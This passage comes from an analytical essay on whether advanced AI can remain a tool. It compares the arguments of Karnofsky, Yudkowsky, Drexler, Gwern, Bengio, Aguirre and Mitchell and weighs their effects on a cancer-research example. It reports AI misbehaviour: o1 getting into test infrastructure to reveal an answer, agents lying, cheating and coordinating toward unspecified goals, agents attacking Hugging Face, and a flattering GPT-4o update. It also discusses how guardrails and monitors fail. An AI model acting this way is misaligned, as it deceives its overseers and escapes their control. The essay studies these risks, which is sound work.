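Anthropic's bills are a stronger source of pressure. The company has committed to spend about $895 billion on buying and renting equipment, mostly computing power, according to The Tech Portal's account of its filing. That is more than 13 years of sales at the rate of its third-quarter revenue ($16.96 billion). About $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's sales at that rate. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it could survive a pause of some months. But it signed those contracts expecting to grow rapidly, and a long pause would make them much harder to pay for.

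The listing gives employees a reason to watch the share price too. Non-founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day, but must keep most of the rest for up to six months. An employee with much of their wealth in those shares might hesitate to report a problem that would lower the price. But a serious accident would also lower the price, so they might want the company to prevent one.

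Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, which makes it riskier for Anthropic to hide serious problems. American rules also require listed companies to report an important cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is important. But these rules are meant to protect investors. They cover attacks on the company's own systems and were not written for attacks by its models on other people's systems.

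On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later, Anthropic announced the six-week delay to its next big training run. That is a good early sign, though a company that has just raised more than $80 billion can easily afford a six-week delay. A better test would come if money were short and a competitor had just released a superior model. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which was meant for that kind of situation.

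### From today's models to AGI

The record so far is mostly about premature release, with little evidence about developers who might use AI to benefit themselves at other people's expense. Nobody has publicly shown that a company gave its models a secret loyalty, but a company that had done so would be unlikely to disclose it. None of the pauses aimed to protect jobs or slow the social changes that AI might bring. Companies held back because they feared losing control of their models or helping criminals, so there is no sign yet that they will hold back a product that causes harm while working as intended.

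All the known accidents were also small enough for the companies to pay for, whereas the incentive argument is strongest when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns. A company's good behaviour after an attack on one business is therefore only weak evidence of how it would behave if the danger were a thousand times greater and the profits were greater too.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is limited evidence that releasing AI systems is safe. Suppose developers had made 100 major releases, each with the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe, and none had occurred. That record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 3% per release (0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 5%). A 2% risk would still be consistent with it, and would be intolerable if the catastrophe could kill everyone. AGI would also differ from earlier models, so even this limit might not apply to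 it.

Developers have mostly relied on learning from their mistakes. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o's update after three days, improved its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face and restricted internet access after September's incident. This works well as long as people can see the mistakes and undo them. Optimists can reasonably say that smaller accidents will teach companies and governments what they need to know before AGI arrives. But the same months showed that a company may be slow to notice what its systems are doing, and a more capable system could do far more in a week than those agents did.

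In each of the 2026 accidents, an AI system was pursuing a goal over many steps, with tools that let it act on other computers. The GPT-4o update, by contrast, caused harm only through what it told people, and OpenAI could undo the change within days.

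## Whether advanced AI can remain a tool

Developers could avoid accidents like those of 2026 if advanced AI only answered questions and left people to act on the answers. Some critics think a very capable system could not remain such a tool. Others think it could, but expect customers to buy agents instead. If customer demand is the only obstacle, laws could still keep AI a tool.

### A map service for every problem

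*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) made the best-known early case for keeping AI a tool. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research group. The institute's researchers expected AGI to pursue a goal, so they wanted to work out which goals would be safe. Karnofsky thought they had overlooked the simpler option of building a tool.

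His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Tricking her would serve no purpose, because the program has no goal of getting her to go anywhere.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two short programs that start the same way. Both use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows the user the calculation, the action's likely effects and the alternatives. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can make the program show the action instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky thought they could do this in nearly all existing software, so he expected AGI to work as a tool by default.

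A tool in Karnofsky's sense has no goal. This makes it different from an agent locked in a box and asked questions, which would still have a goal and might manipulate the people outside to achieve it.

One objection was that even a tool would have to act to gather data. Karnofsky answered that it could work with the data it had and recommend what else to collect, and that its users could later automate steps that had proved reliable. Another objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's research on safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair reply to the institute, but in making it he conceded that somebody would have to prevent people from building agents.

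### Dangerous advice

Yudkowsky answered later in 2012 that "show it" leaves out most of the difficulty. A map service chooses among known roads, but a system that has to cure a disease must search through more plans than anyone could list, and it returns whichever high-scoring plan it finds. Suppose a health minister asks for the fastest way to end a malaria outbreak, and the best-scoring plan would also kill the insects that pollinate local crops. The system could recommend this plan without any hostile goal, because nobody included crops in the score. The plan would do the same harm whether people or the system carried it out.

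People may also be unable to check the advice. A chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions. If a system recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists could not tell by reading it whether it would work.

The system also has to choose what to tell the user. If it chose its reports by their results, it could choose a false one. For example, if a user asked how to end a dispute with a neighbour, the system could falsely warn her that the neighbour is violent, because the warning might make her move away, which would end the dispute.

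Yudkowsky also doubted that software is naturally a tool. A car's stability control brakes a wheel without the driver's permission, and a high-frequency trading program places orders without a banker approving each one. Many programs run this way, but people forget them and notice the ones that prompt users for input.

A tool can be dangerous for these reasons, but it may still be less dangerous than an agent. Biologists who cannot judge a protein by reading its sequence can still make a little of it and test it on cells, and a tool gives them time to do so. The human step adds safety only to the extent that people can test a plan before they commit to it, so it adds little when a plan works only if everybody adopts it at once. Yudkowsky himself allowed that a system that only planned might turn out to be the best choice, but he denied that it was an obvious choice or that people could build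 it safely without the kind of research his institute did.

### Many services instead of one mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questions whether superintelligence has to be a single mind. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a particular job. One of these jobs is to develop new services.

Drexler observes that AI research is itself a set of tasks, such as proposing a design, training it and testing the result. Researchers can automate these tasks one at a time, and each improvement speeds up later ones. Progress could become extremely fast without any system rewriting itself or having a goal beyond its task. If someone needs a service that doesn't exist, the collection of systems can produce it, so the collection is general even though each system is limited. Drexler summarizes this in his workshop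 slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019): "Automated service development is general intelligence".

Knowledge can be separate from goals. A translation service, for example, could know more about the world than any human translator, because that knowledge helps it interpret ambiguous sentences, and still do nothing except translate.

Drexler also has an answer to the problem of manipulative advice. A system could score each report by what would happen if the client read it, or score each action by what would happen if the client took it:

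- Score of a report = expected value, given that the client reads the report
- Score of an action = expected value, given that the client takes the action

The first rule rewards manipulation, because a false report can change what the client does. Under the second rule, the score for moving house already assumes that she moves, so frightening her into moving cannot raise it. The second rule improves on a vague instruction to "be helpful". But somebody still has to choose the wording of the advice, and Drexler accepts that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was a mild example.

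The weakest part of Drexler's model is the boundary between a set of services and an agent. If one service finds likely customers, another writes to them, and a third changes the approach according to who replies, then without a person involved between those steps, the three together pursue sales as an agent would. Drexler recognises the problem and lists the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study. He also warns that the services could help people build dangerous agents.

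### Why agents might earn more and learn better

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, makes the strongest case that tool AIs will give way to agents. Branwen argues that agents are more valuable to their owners than tools and also become more intelligent. The word "want" in the title is a joke about incentives, and the argument does not assume that tools have desires.

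The economic claim is that waiting for human approval slows AI down. Suppose, as an invented example, that a job has 50 steps, each taking the AI one minute and a person five minutes to approve. The job takes 300 minutes with approval and 50 without it, so an agent that acts without approval is six times as fast. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 255 minutes with approval and 5 without it, making the agent 51 times as fast. The agent's relative advantage therefore grows as AI gets faster. An owner can reduce the gap by requiring approval only at important points. With two approvals, the faster system would need 15 minutes, which the owner may find acceptable.

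The claim about learning is less obvious. A system that can choose its own data needs less of it, because it can skip data that would add little. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose, between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, above which a drug becomes toxic. If it tests doses at random, it needs roughly 1,000 tests to locate the limit to within about a milligram. If it tests the middle of the remaining range each time, it halves the range with every test and needs about ten. In general, if ε is the acceptable error, the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/ε when doses are chosen at random and to log(1/ε) when they are chosen carefully.

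An AI that acts also produces data that no existing dataset contains. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of human Go players, but the program became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it try positions that never occurred in the human games. Gwern adds that records of expert behaviour leave out the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them. A tool that learns only from such records may fail dangerously in an unfamiliar situation.

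However, he uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's choice of which part of a sentence to attend to and how long to keep computing. Such choices can make a system more accurate without letting it affect anything outside the computer. The drug laboratory could let a program choose each dose while people ran the tests. Go players now analyse their own games with programs that learned by self-play, so a system can learn by acting and then serve as a tool. The argument about learning shows that developers have reason to train systems through action, but not that they must sell systems that act.

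### What happened to language models

Early language models were close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict the next word of a text, and it could affect the world only through what people did with its output. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* compares how the claims of Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Gwern have held up. In the early days of ChatGPT, Karnofsky looked right about much. The most general AI system at the time did little except answer questions, and it had gained most of its ability by predicting a fixed collection of text.

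Turning such a model into an agent took little code. A program gives the model a goal and asks for the next action in words. The program then carries out the action, adds the result to the text and asks again. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) showed that language models could alternate between reasoning and acting in this way. In spring 2023, hobbyists put GPT-4 in a similar loop and called it Auto-GPT. It often got stuck or repeated itself.

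Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models specifically for long tasks. In July 2025 xAI said it had used reinforcement learning on Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. This supports Gwern's claim that action improves performance, although the models learned to predict first and still got most of their knowledge about the world that way.

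Karnofsky had relied on programmers being able to separate calculation from execution. They can do this by replacing "do it" with "show it", but another programmer can change it back.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares go further in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its makers want that. One example is OpenAI's o1, which in a 2024 security test found that the computer it was supposed to attack had not started. It got into the software that ran the test and started the computer in a way that revealed the answer. This is good evidence that a system may use means nobody intended, but weaker evidence that tools turn into agents by themselves, because the testers had already given o1 a goal and the ability to run commands.

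Companies have adopted agents quickly, but not very deeply. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. These figures are self-reported, and a company can count as scaling agents if it uses them in one department. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, no more than 10% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in any particular function, such as marketing or software engineering. In the 2026 survey, 37% reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier, so many companies are evidently buying agents before they can show that AI pays.

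Usage data also suggest that people are less involved when they build AI into a routine process. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found that businesses handed whole tasks to Claude in 77% of the use it studied through the company's programming interface, compared with about half of the conversations in its ordinary chat product. Handing over a task doesn't always mean letting a system act, since the task may be only to translate a page.

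Gwern's economic prediction has therefore held up best. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had expected. He had also predicted that competition would give people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that prediction has held up better so far. As far as is publicly known, companies mostly delegate work such as coding and customer service to AI, while people set the companies' goals.

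### A scientist without goals

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in September 2026 that agents had "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified". He wants to develop advanced AI that instead explains and predicts but does not try to achieve anything.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it "Scientist AI". It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. In the ideal version, the system consults every theory and gives more weight to those that the data support:

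P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose someone asks whether an action would cause serious harm, and three theories fit the evidence:

| Theory | Probability that the theory is true | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| B | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| C | 10% | 40% | 4.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 6.1% |

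A system that relied only on the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 1%. Scientist AI would estimate it at about 6%, because it also includes an unlikely theory under which the action is very dangerous. No real system could evaluate every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum over all of them. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would bring the approximation closer to the single correct answer, making the system both safer and more accurate.

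They propose three uses for it. It could help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments. It could act as a guardrail, estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. It could also help researchers find safer ways to build superintelligence.

A predictor might still acquire something like a goal by accident. Developers might, for example, reward an election-forecasting system whenever its forecasts come true. A forecast that a candidate will lose may keep her supporters at home, making her loss more likely. With enough training, the system could learn to favour forecasts that help make themselves come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose having such a system predict what would happen if it did not exist or if its answers had no effect.

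In the summer of 2026 Bengio's research group published a more formal argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Its central idea is "consequence invariance", which means that training never rewards the system for what its answers cause. As LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains, the score depends only on how well the system's hypotheses explain the data. (LawZero is the non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI.)

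The training also separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Suppose a thousand web pages claim that a supplement cures arthritis. A model that imitates text learns to repeat the claim. Scientist AI should learn to explain why the pages contain it, perhaps because the people who wrote them sell the supplement, and can then give the claim itself a low probability. The aim is for the model to learn from what people write without picking up their motives. Separate code that people can inspect handles web searches and any other tool use the wider system needs.

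LawZero argues that a dangerous predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and that nothing in the training encourages this. Suppose a harmful plan would work only if ten particular answers were all wrong. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of all ten being wrong would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. But if a single hidden cause could produce all ten errors, the chance might be close to 1%. The argument therefore depends on showing that training creates no such cause, which is why the result holds only under stated conditions. It is not yet known whether a real neural network can meet those conditions.

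By late 2026 the project had a mathematical framework but had not yet demonstrated a product. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero planned to show its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail. LawZero had started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors. Anthropic raised about 2,000 times as much when it went public.

The most serious objection is that an excellent predictor can easily be turned into an agent. A user could ask which of 1,000 possible actions would be most likely to make a company bankrupt, have a simple program carry out that action, and then ask again. The combined system would pursue the user's goal even though the predictor had none of its own. LawZero's guardrail is meant to withhold dangerous answers, but somebody with a copy of the model could remove it. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado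 una solución* (2026), Bengio accepts that his technical work also needs good governance, because people could use even a safe method to do harm. His design addresses the danger that a system develops goals nobody gave it, and leaves misuse largely to laws and institutions.

The guardrail also has to be highly capable and reliable. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio's view that it must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, so it would need resources on the scale of the leading developers. Even a rare error could be enough for an agent that kept trying. If the guardrail wrongly approved one dangerous action in 10,000, and its errors were independent, an agent that proposed 10,000 different dangerous actions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The operator would therefore have to stop the agent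 after the guardrail had rejected a few of its actions.

### Limits on autonomy

Aguirre would rely on a limit that applies to every developer, whatever their methods. He would bar full AGI, which combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and permit systems with only one or two of the three. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, treats systems with one of these features as the least worrying. An auction bot is autonomous, a small language model is general and AlphaGo is highly capable, but none of them could broadly replace people.

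Systems with two of the features would need much more care. An expert adviser on every subject would be general and intelligent, but would leave the decisions to people. A self-driving car can be autonomous and very good at driving without being general. An assistant that ran errands on its own might be autonomous and general, but well below expert level in ability.

Aguirre also wants guarantees of human control. He means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for other dangerous machines. One such reason would be a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, for example that a person can always shut it down. Programmers can now prove simple properties of short programs, but nobody can do this for a large neural network. Aguirre hopes that AI will make much harder proofs possible, starting with the ordinary software that surrounds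 the network.

He accepts that under his policy cures would arrive later than they might with AGI, but he thinks people could still get almost everything they want from AI.

Aguirre's rule is easy to apply at the extremes but hard to apply to the best current products, which fall in the middle. GPT-6 Astra, for example, would be permitted only if its autonomy counts as less than "high". Autonomy is also the easiest of the three to change after release. A company could sell an expert adviser well within the limit, and a customer could write a short program that turns it into an agent. A regulator would therefore have to control how people use the most capable models as well as how developers build them. Controlling use would be nearly impossible for models that anyone can download and modify, so Aguirre wants strict limits on which of these models developers may release.

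Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents later attacked, focus on autonomy alone. Their 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*, grades systems by how much control people hand over:

| Level | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes |
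| Tool user | Which function to run, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

They argue that risks to people rise with each level of autonomy. A chatbot that misunderstands a request gives a bad answer, while an agent with access to someone's email can send that person's private messages to strangers. The agent's flexibility increases the risk, because each additional program it can use is another way for an error or an attacker to do harm. They find clear benefits in partly autonomous systems but none in full autonomy that would justify its dangers.

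In one of their examples, from 1980, American warning computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews prepared to take off. Officers then compared the alert with other warning systems and found that there was no attack, a check that a fully automated response would have left out.

The case for keeping people involved is convincing when a mistake would be irreversible. But the top level, read literally, includes many coding agents that companies already use, since these write and run new programs. Such an agent may be less dangerous, if it is confined to a test computer that holds nothing valuable, than a simpler one that can move money. Limiting what a system can affect would probably do more good than limiting whether it can write code.

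Human approval can also become a formality. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of the overrides were sensible because the warnings were irrelevant. But people who see many irrelevant warnings may stop reading them carefully, and someone who approves hundreds of actions by an AI agent every day could also stop checking them carefully.

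### Impossible or uncompetitive

Capable AI tools exist as of 2026. The same models that run agents also answer questions for hundreds of millions of people, and a provider can refuse to connect them to anything else. Systems far beyond today's may need so much training in taking actions that they keep pursuing goals even when people only ask them questions. Scientist AI is an attempt to show that this can be avoided, but nobody has yet built it at a scale that would settle the question.

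The evidence is much better that tools lose customers to agents when nothing restrains the market. The effect depends on who pays for mistakes. In the example of the 50-step job, a person took 250 minutes to approve every step, which would cost $250 at $60 an hour. Suppose approval prevents a 1% chance of an error that would cost the owner $10,000 and other people $90,000. Approval is then worth $1,000 to everyone together but only $100 to the owner, which is less than it costs, so she will drop it. If she had to pay for all the damage, she would keep it. Without such a rule, a company that kept approvals would charge more and work more slowly than its competitors.

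Governments already require people to make some decisions that software could make. In most countries, a program may suggest a prescription drug, but a doctor or another licensed professional has to prescribe it. Since 2018, European data-protection law has generally given people the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for consent and some contracts. Such rules can survive commercial pressure because they apply to every competitor.

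Rules that keep AI a tool are easiest to enforce when the decision leaves a record, as a prescription does. An agent that runs on a company's own computers may leave no record that outsiders can see. Regulators would have a better chance of enforcing the rules through the few companies that host the most capable models, since those companies can tell when a customer's program is calling a model thousands of times in a row and acting on the answers.

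## How each argument changes if AGI is a tool or an agent

If laws kept advanced AI a tool, some of the six arguments about AGI would become much weaker and others would hardly change. A hypothetical example is a system with the abilities of AGI whose owner wants a cure for pancreatic cancer, which killed about 467,000 people in 2022.

As a tool, the system reads the research, proposes hypotheses and designs trials, and scientists decide what to do with its proposals. As an agent, it runs the laboratory and spends the budget. According to the review *Autonomous AI research agents in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma immunology*, such an agent revises its own plan as results come in, within limits set by people.

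Early versions of the tool exist. When asked for existing compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist suggested KIRA6, which nobody had tested against that cancer. Clinical Laboratory International reports that KIRA6 selectively killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. No patient has tried it for this purpose, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that Co-Scientist's suggestions still need rigorous testing.

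### A cure for one cancer

An agent would find the cure sooner than a tool, but perhaps not by much. Suppose the project needs 50 rounds of experiments followed by three years of clinical trials. These figures are invented:

| | Scientists alone | With a tool | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells grow and respond to a drug | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Laboratory work | 1 day | 1 day | 6 hours |
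| Analysis and planning | 7 days | 1 day | Minutes |
| 50 rounds | 750 days | 450 days | About 363 days |
| Total, including trials | 5.1 years | 4.2 years | 4.0 years |

The tool saves more than three quarters as much time as the agent, because cells and patients respond no faster to an agent. But it still takes nearly three months longer, and about 110,000 people would die of pancreatic cancer in that time.

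Human approval slows research much more when the experiments are quick. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots make and test new materials while an AI system proposes the next experiment. The lab works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Waiting a day for approval after each experiment would remove most of that advantage.

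An agent could also pursue thousands of ideas at once without a scientist to supervise each one. But somebody still has to test the ideas, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as the new bottleneck in science.

Amodei makes his case for faster cures with an agent in mind. He describes AI that performs and directs nearly everything biologists do, not "merely a tool to analyze data". However, he includes a system that only tells people which experiments to run, as a senior scientist tells graduate students. A tool could do that too, as long as the people were free to refuse.

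Stopping a tool is easy, because nothing happens unless the scientists act on its proposals. To stop an agent, someone has to notice that it is going wrong and intervene. The A-Lab's robots halt and alert a graduate student when a rack jams or a sample spills, but an experiment based on a false assumption wouldn't trigger that alert. An agent that controls money is even harder to stop, because it may already have signed contracts with suppliers. Its owner could limit the damage by releasing the budget a week at a time. The agent also could not legally test a drug on patients without approval from ethics committees and regulators.

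Someone also has to take responsibility for mistakes. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that tests hypotheses about genes. In one round, it grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated every gene beginning with "CD" as related. These families made no biological sense, and separate AI auditors later found the error, which undermined the round's conclusion. A scientist who used the system compared working with it to supervising a graduate student early in their training.

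A scientist who acts on a tool's mistake is responsible, as she would be for trusting a faulty instrument. If an agent makes the mistake, its owner, its developer and whoever set its goal can blame one another, and the agent may have based dozens of further experiments on the error before anyone checks. Drug companies seem to want a person to be responsible. Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, told R&D World that the companies are converging on a rule that people must review a language model's output before it goes to a regulator.

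### The six arguments compared

| Argument | If AGI is a tool | If AGI is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| It would end suffering | Most of the cures, somewhat later | Cures sooner, but more ways to cause new suffering |
| It is worth a high risk of death | Little need to take such a risk | Much weaker if tools could find the same cures |
| Someone will build it anyway | Weaker about accidents, hardly changed about hostile states | Strong only if the winner can control it |
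| Specific benefits are a better goal | Weaker, because people choose each problem | Stronger |
| It would damage flourishing | People keep control but may lose achievement | People may lose both |
| Developers lack reasons to deploy it responsibly | Fewer accidents, but misuse remains | Accidents and misuse |

Bostrom got his 97% limit on acceptable risk by comparing superintelligence with never having it. If tools could provide the same long lives ten years later, launching the agent now would benefit only the people who would otherwise die during those ten years. If the tools carried no risk of extinction and, as in his model, 2.5% of people died each year, launching the agent now would raise life expectancy only if its chance of killing everyone were below about 21%. With the actual death rate of 0.75%, the limit would be about 7%. Someone who thinks tools would never slow ageing can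 keep Bostrom's 97% limit.

The argument that someone will build AGI anyway combines a fear of careless companies with a fear of authoritarian states. If everyone were building tools, a careless company would be less likely to lose control of its system. But a dictator's police could still use a tool to predict who was likely to organise a protest, so democracies would still have a reason to stay ahead. People could also make a new version of the argument, that somebody might turn a tool into an agent anyway.

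### Whether agents would make people obsolete

Some writers on online forums oppose superhuman agents even if the agents are safe and do exactly what people want. They argue that such agents would leave people nothing worthwhile to invent or discover, and that it matters who makes a discovery as well as whether anyone makes it. On this view, a world where loyal agents had cured every disease could still be a catastrophe. These writers would prefer superhumanly intelligent systems with no will of their own, which people could use to extend their own thinking.

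This argument assumes that a tool would leave people much more to do than an agent would. Robin, a system developed by the research organisation FutureHouse, is a useful test because people carried out all of its experiments. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe entering the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed about 550 papers, proposed helping certain cells in the eye to clear away waste, and ranked 30 drugs that might do so. Scientists tested some of the drugs on cells and uploaded the results. Robin analysed the results and suggested more drugs, including ripasudil, a glaucoma treatment, which worked best.

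*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) says that people did the physical experiments but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". This is a slight exaggeration. People chose the disease, replaced one of the materials that Robin, the AI system, had specified, wrote the instructions its analysis depended on, and checked the results. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the cells' activity 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found only a 1.75-fold increase. That difference would matter a lot to anyone deciding whether to pay for a trial.

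Still, Robin did most of the work that a scientist would be proud of and left the pipetting to people. For a researcher who cares about achievement, a tool that does nearly all the thinking could be as bad as an agent. Her working day might be worse, because an agent with robots would do the pipetting too.

Mathematicians already face a similar threat from models that write a proof when someone asks for one, which are close to pure tools. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices in August 2026 to discuss what would be left for people to do. Reactions in the field range from shrugs to an existential crisis, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. One person interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*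 said that people feel less threatened by AI that works like a powerful search engine than by AI that proves results. Both kinds of AI are tools, so the threat seems to depend more on how much of the thinking a system does than on whether it acts.

In a more hopeful example from the same article, Alonso Castillo-Ramirez got ChatGPT to construct a mathematical object that would have been very difficult for him to find otherwise, and he used it in a larger project of his own. Tools can also help people who are not experts. Families affected by a rare cancer that no company studies could use a general tool to plan research they could not plan alone.

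Defenders of tools can also argue that people would still choose the goals, such as curing pancreatic cancer before baldness. This is a good reason to prefer tools if the worry is about control, but it only partly answers the worry about achievement. Paying for a cathedral doesn't make someone its architect, and far fewer people could find work choosing research goals than now work as researchers.

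Obsolescence would also probably not be a catastrophe if people were otherwise healthy and free. A reply to the online post *In defence of the human agency* objects that curing cancer is a goal people really have, and that AI companies aren't trying to stop anyone from doing research. That is true, but the freedom to do research is worth less if funders give all their money to machines that get results sooner.

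### Obedient tools and reckless owners

Keeping AI a tool mainly reduces the danger that a system will pursue goals its operators don't share. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* lists three other sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, structural problems such as arms races, and accidents in complex systems. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrollable system to a pet tiger. A chainsaw has no aims of its own, but someone can still use it to do terrible harm.

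In the cancer example, the company that owns the system might ask it for a trial that makes a weak drug look good. The system could suggest comparing the drug with an outdated treatment and measuring whether tumours shrink instead of whether patients live longer. The company could then truthfully say that people had made every decision.

A power-seeking owner could do much more harm. Anyone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find skilled chemists and persuade them to help. Aguirre warns that AI could give many more people abilities like these and be completely loyal to them. Suppose a plot needs ten experts, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. There is about a 35% chance that nobody does. If a tool replaces seven of the experts, this rises to about 73%. If an agent replaces all ten, no experts are left to report the owner.

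AGI tools would make misuse easier than it is now, and AGI agents would make it easier still. The research organisation RAND notes that specialised biology software generally takes expertise to use, and that AI agents may let people without that expertise use it. A developer can train a tool to refuse dangerous requests, but this offers little protection against misuse by the developer.

A tool also leaves its owner's incentives largely unchanged, since other people still bear much of the harm it causes. If it lets one scientist do the work of five, her employer may dismiss the other four. Aguirre expects large job losses over a period of years even if nobody builds AGI. He suggests that the public own a share of large AI companies and that AI assistants be required to put their users' interests first. Governments would have to adopt these measures in addition to keeping AI a tool.

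### Who could accept a compromise on tools

A workable compromise would probably allow some agents. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that a driverless taxi would be useless if passengers had to specify every action, and that it has no time to consult anyone before avoiding a crash. The compromise could permit agents that, like the taxi, do only one job, including one that chose its own experiments on cancer cells. It could limit general systems to giving advice, with people making the decisions about patients, large sums of money and anything irreversible.

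Several groups could accept this, though each would have to give something up:

- People who want AGI for its cures would get many of them, but later.
- Critics who want specific goals would get human control over which problems to solve, but would have to accept general systems.
- People worried about flourishing would keep more human control, but would have to accept that tools may take over much intellectual work.
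- Developers could sell general advice and narrow agents, but would have to give up general agents, which many customers want.

Mitchell and colleagues oppose only full autonomy, so they would have to concede little. Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI partly for the advisory role.

Aguirre accepts slower cures and argues that people can wait until AGI is safe and almost everyone will still get the benefits. This is plausible if the wait is short, but people who die during it will not benefit. Most patients with advanced pancreatic cancer live less than a year after diagnosis, so a patient who cared only about her own survival would have good reason to reject the compromise. Her reason would be weaker if tools were nearly as fast as agents, as they are in the example.

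A limit on AI agents would require Amodei to give up more than most. He explains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the "powerful AI" he hopes will cure diseases is an agent, and that it is also the AI that worries him most. He might accept a limit that also applied to his competitors and to China, but no one yet has a reliable way to check that a government is not secretly running agents.

Some people would reject the compromise. Huang thinks the danger is small, so he has little reason to give up useful products to avoid it. Yudkowsky thinks even a superhuman system that only gave advice could be extremely dangerous, so he would think the compromise allows too much.
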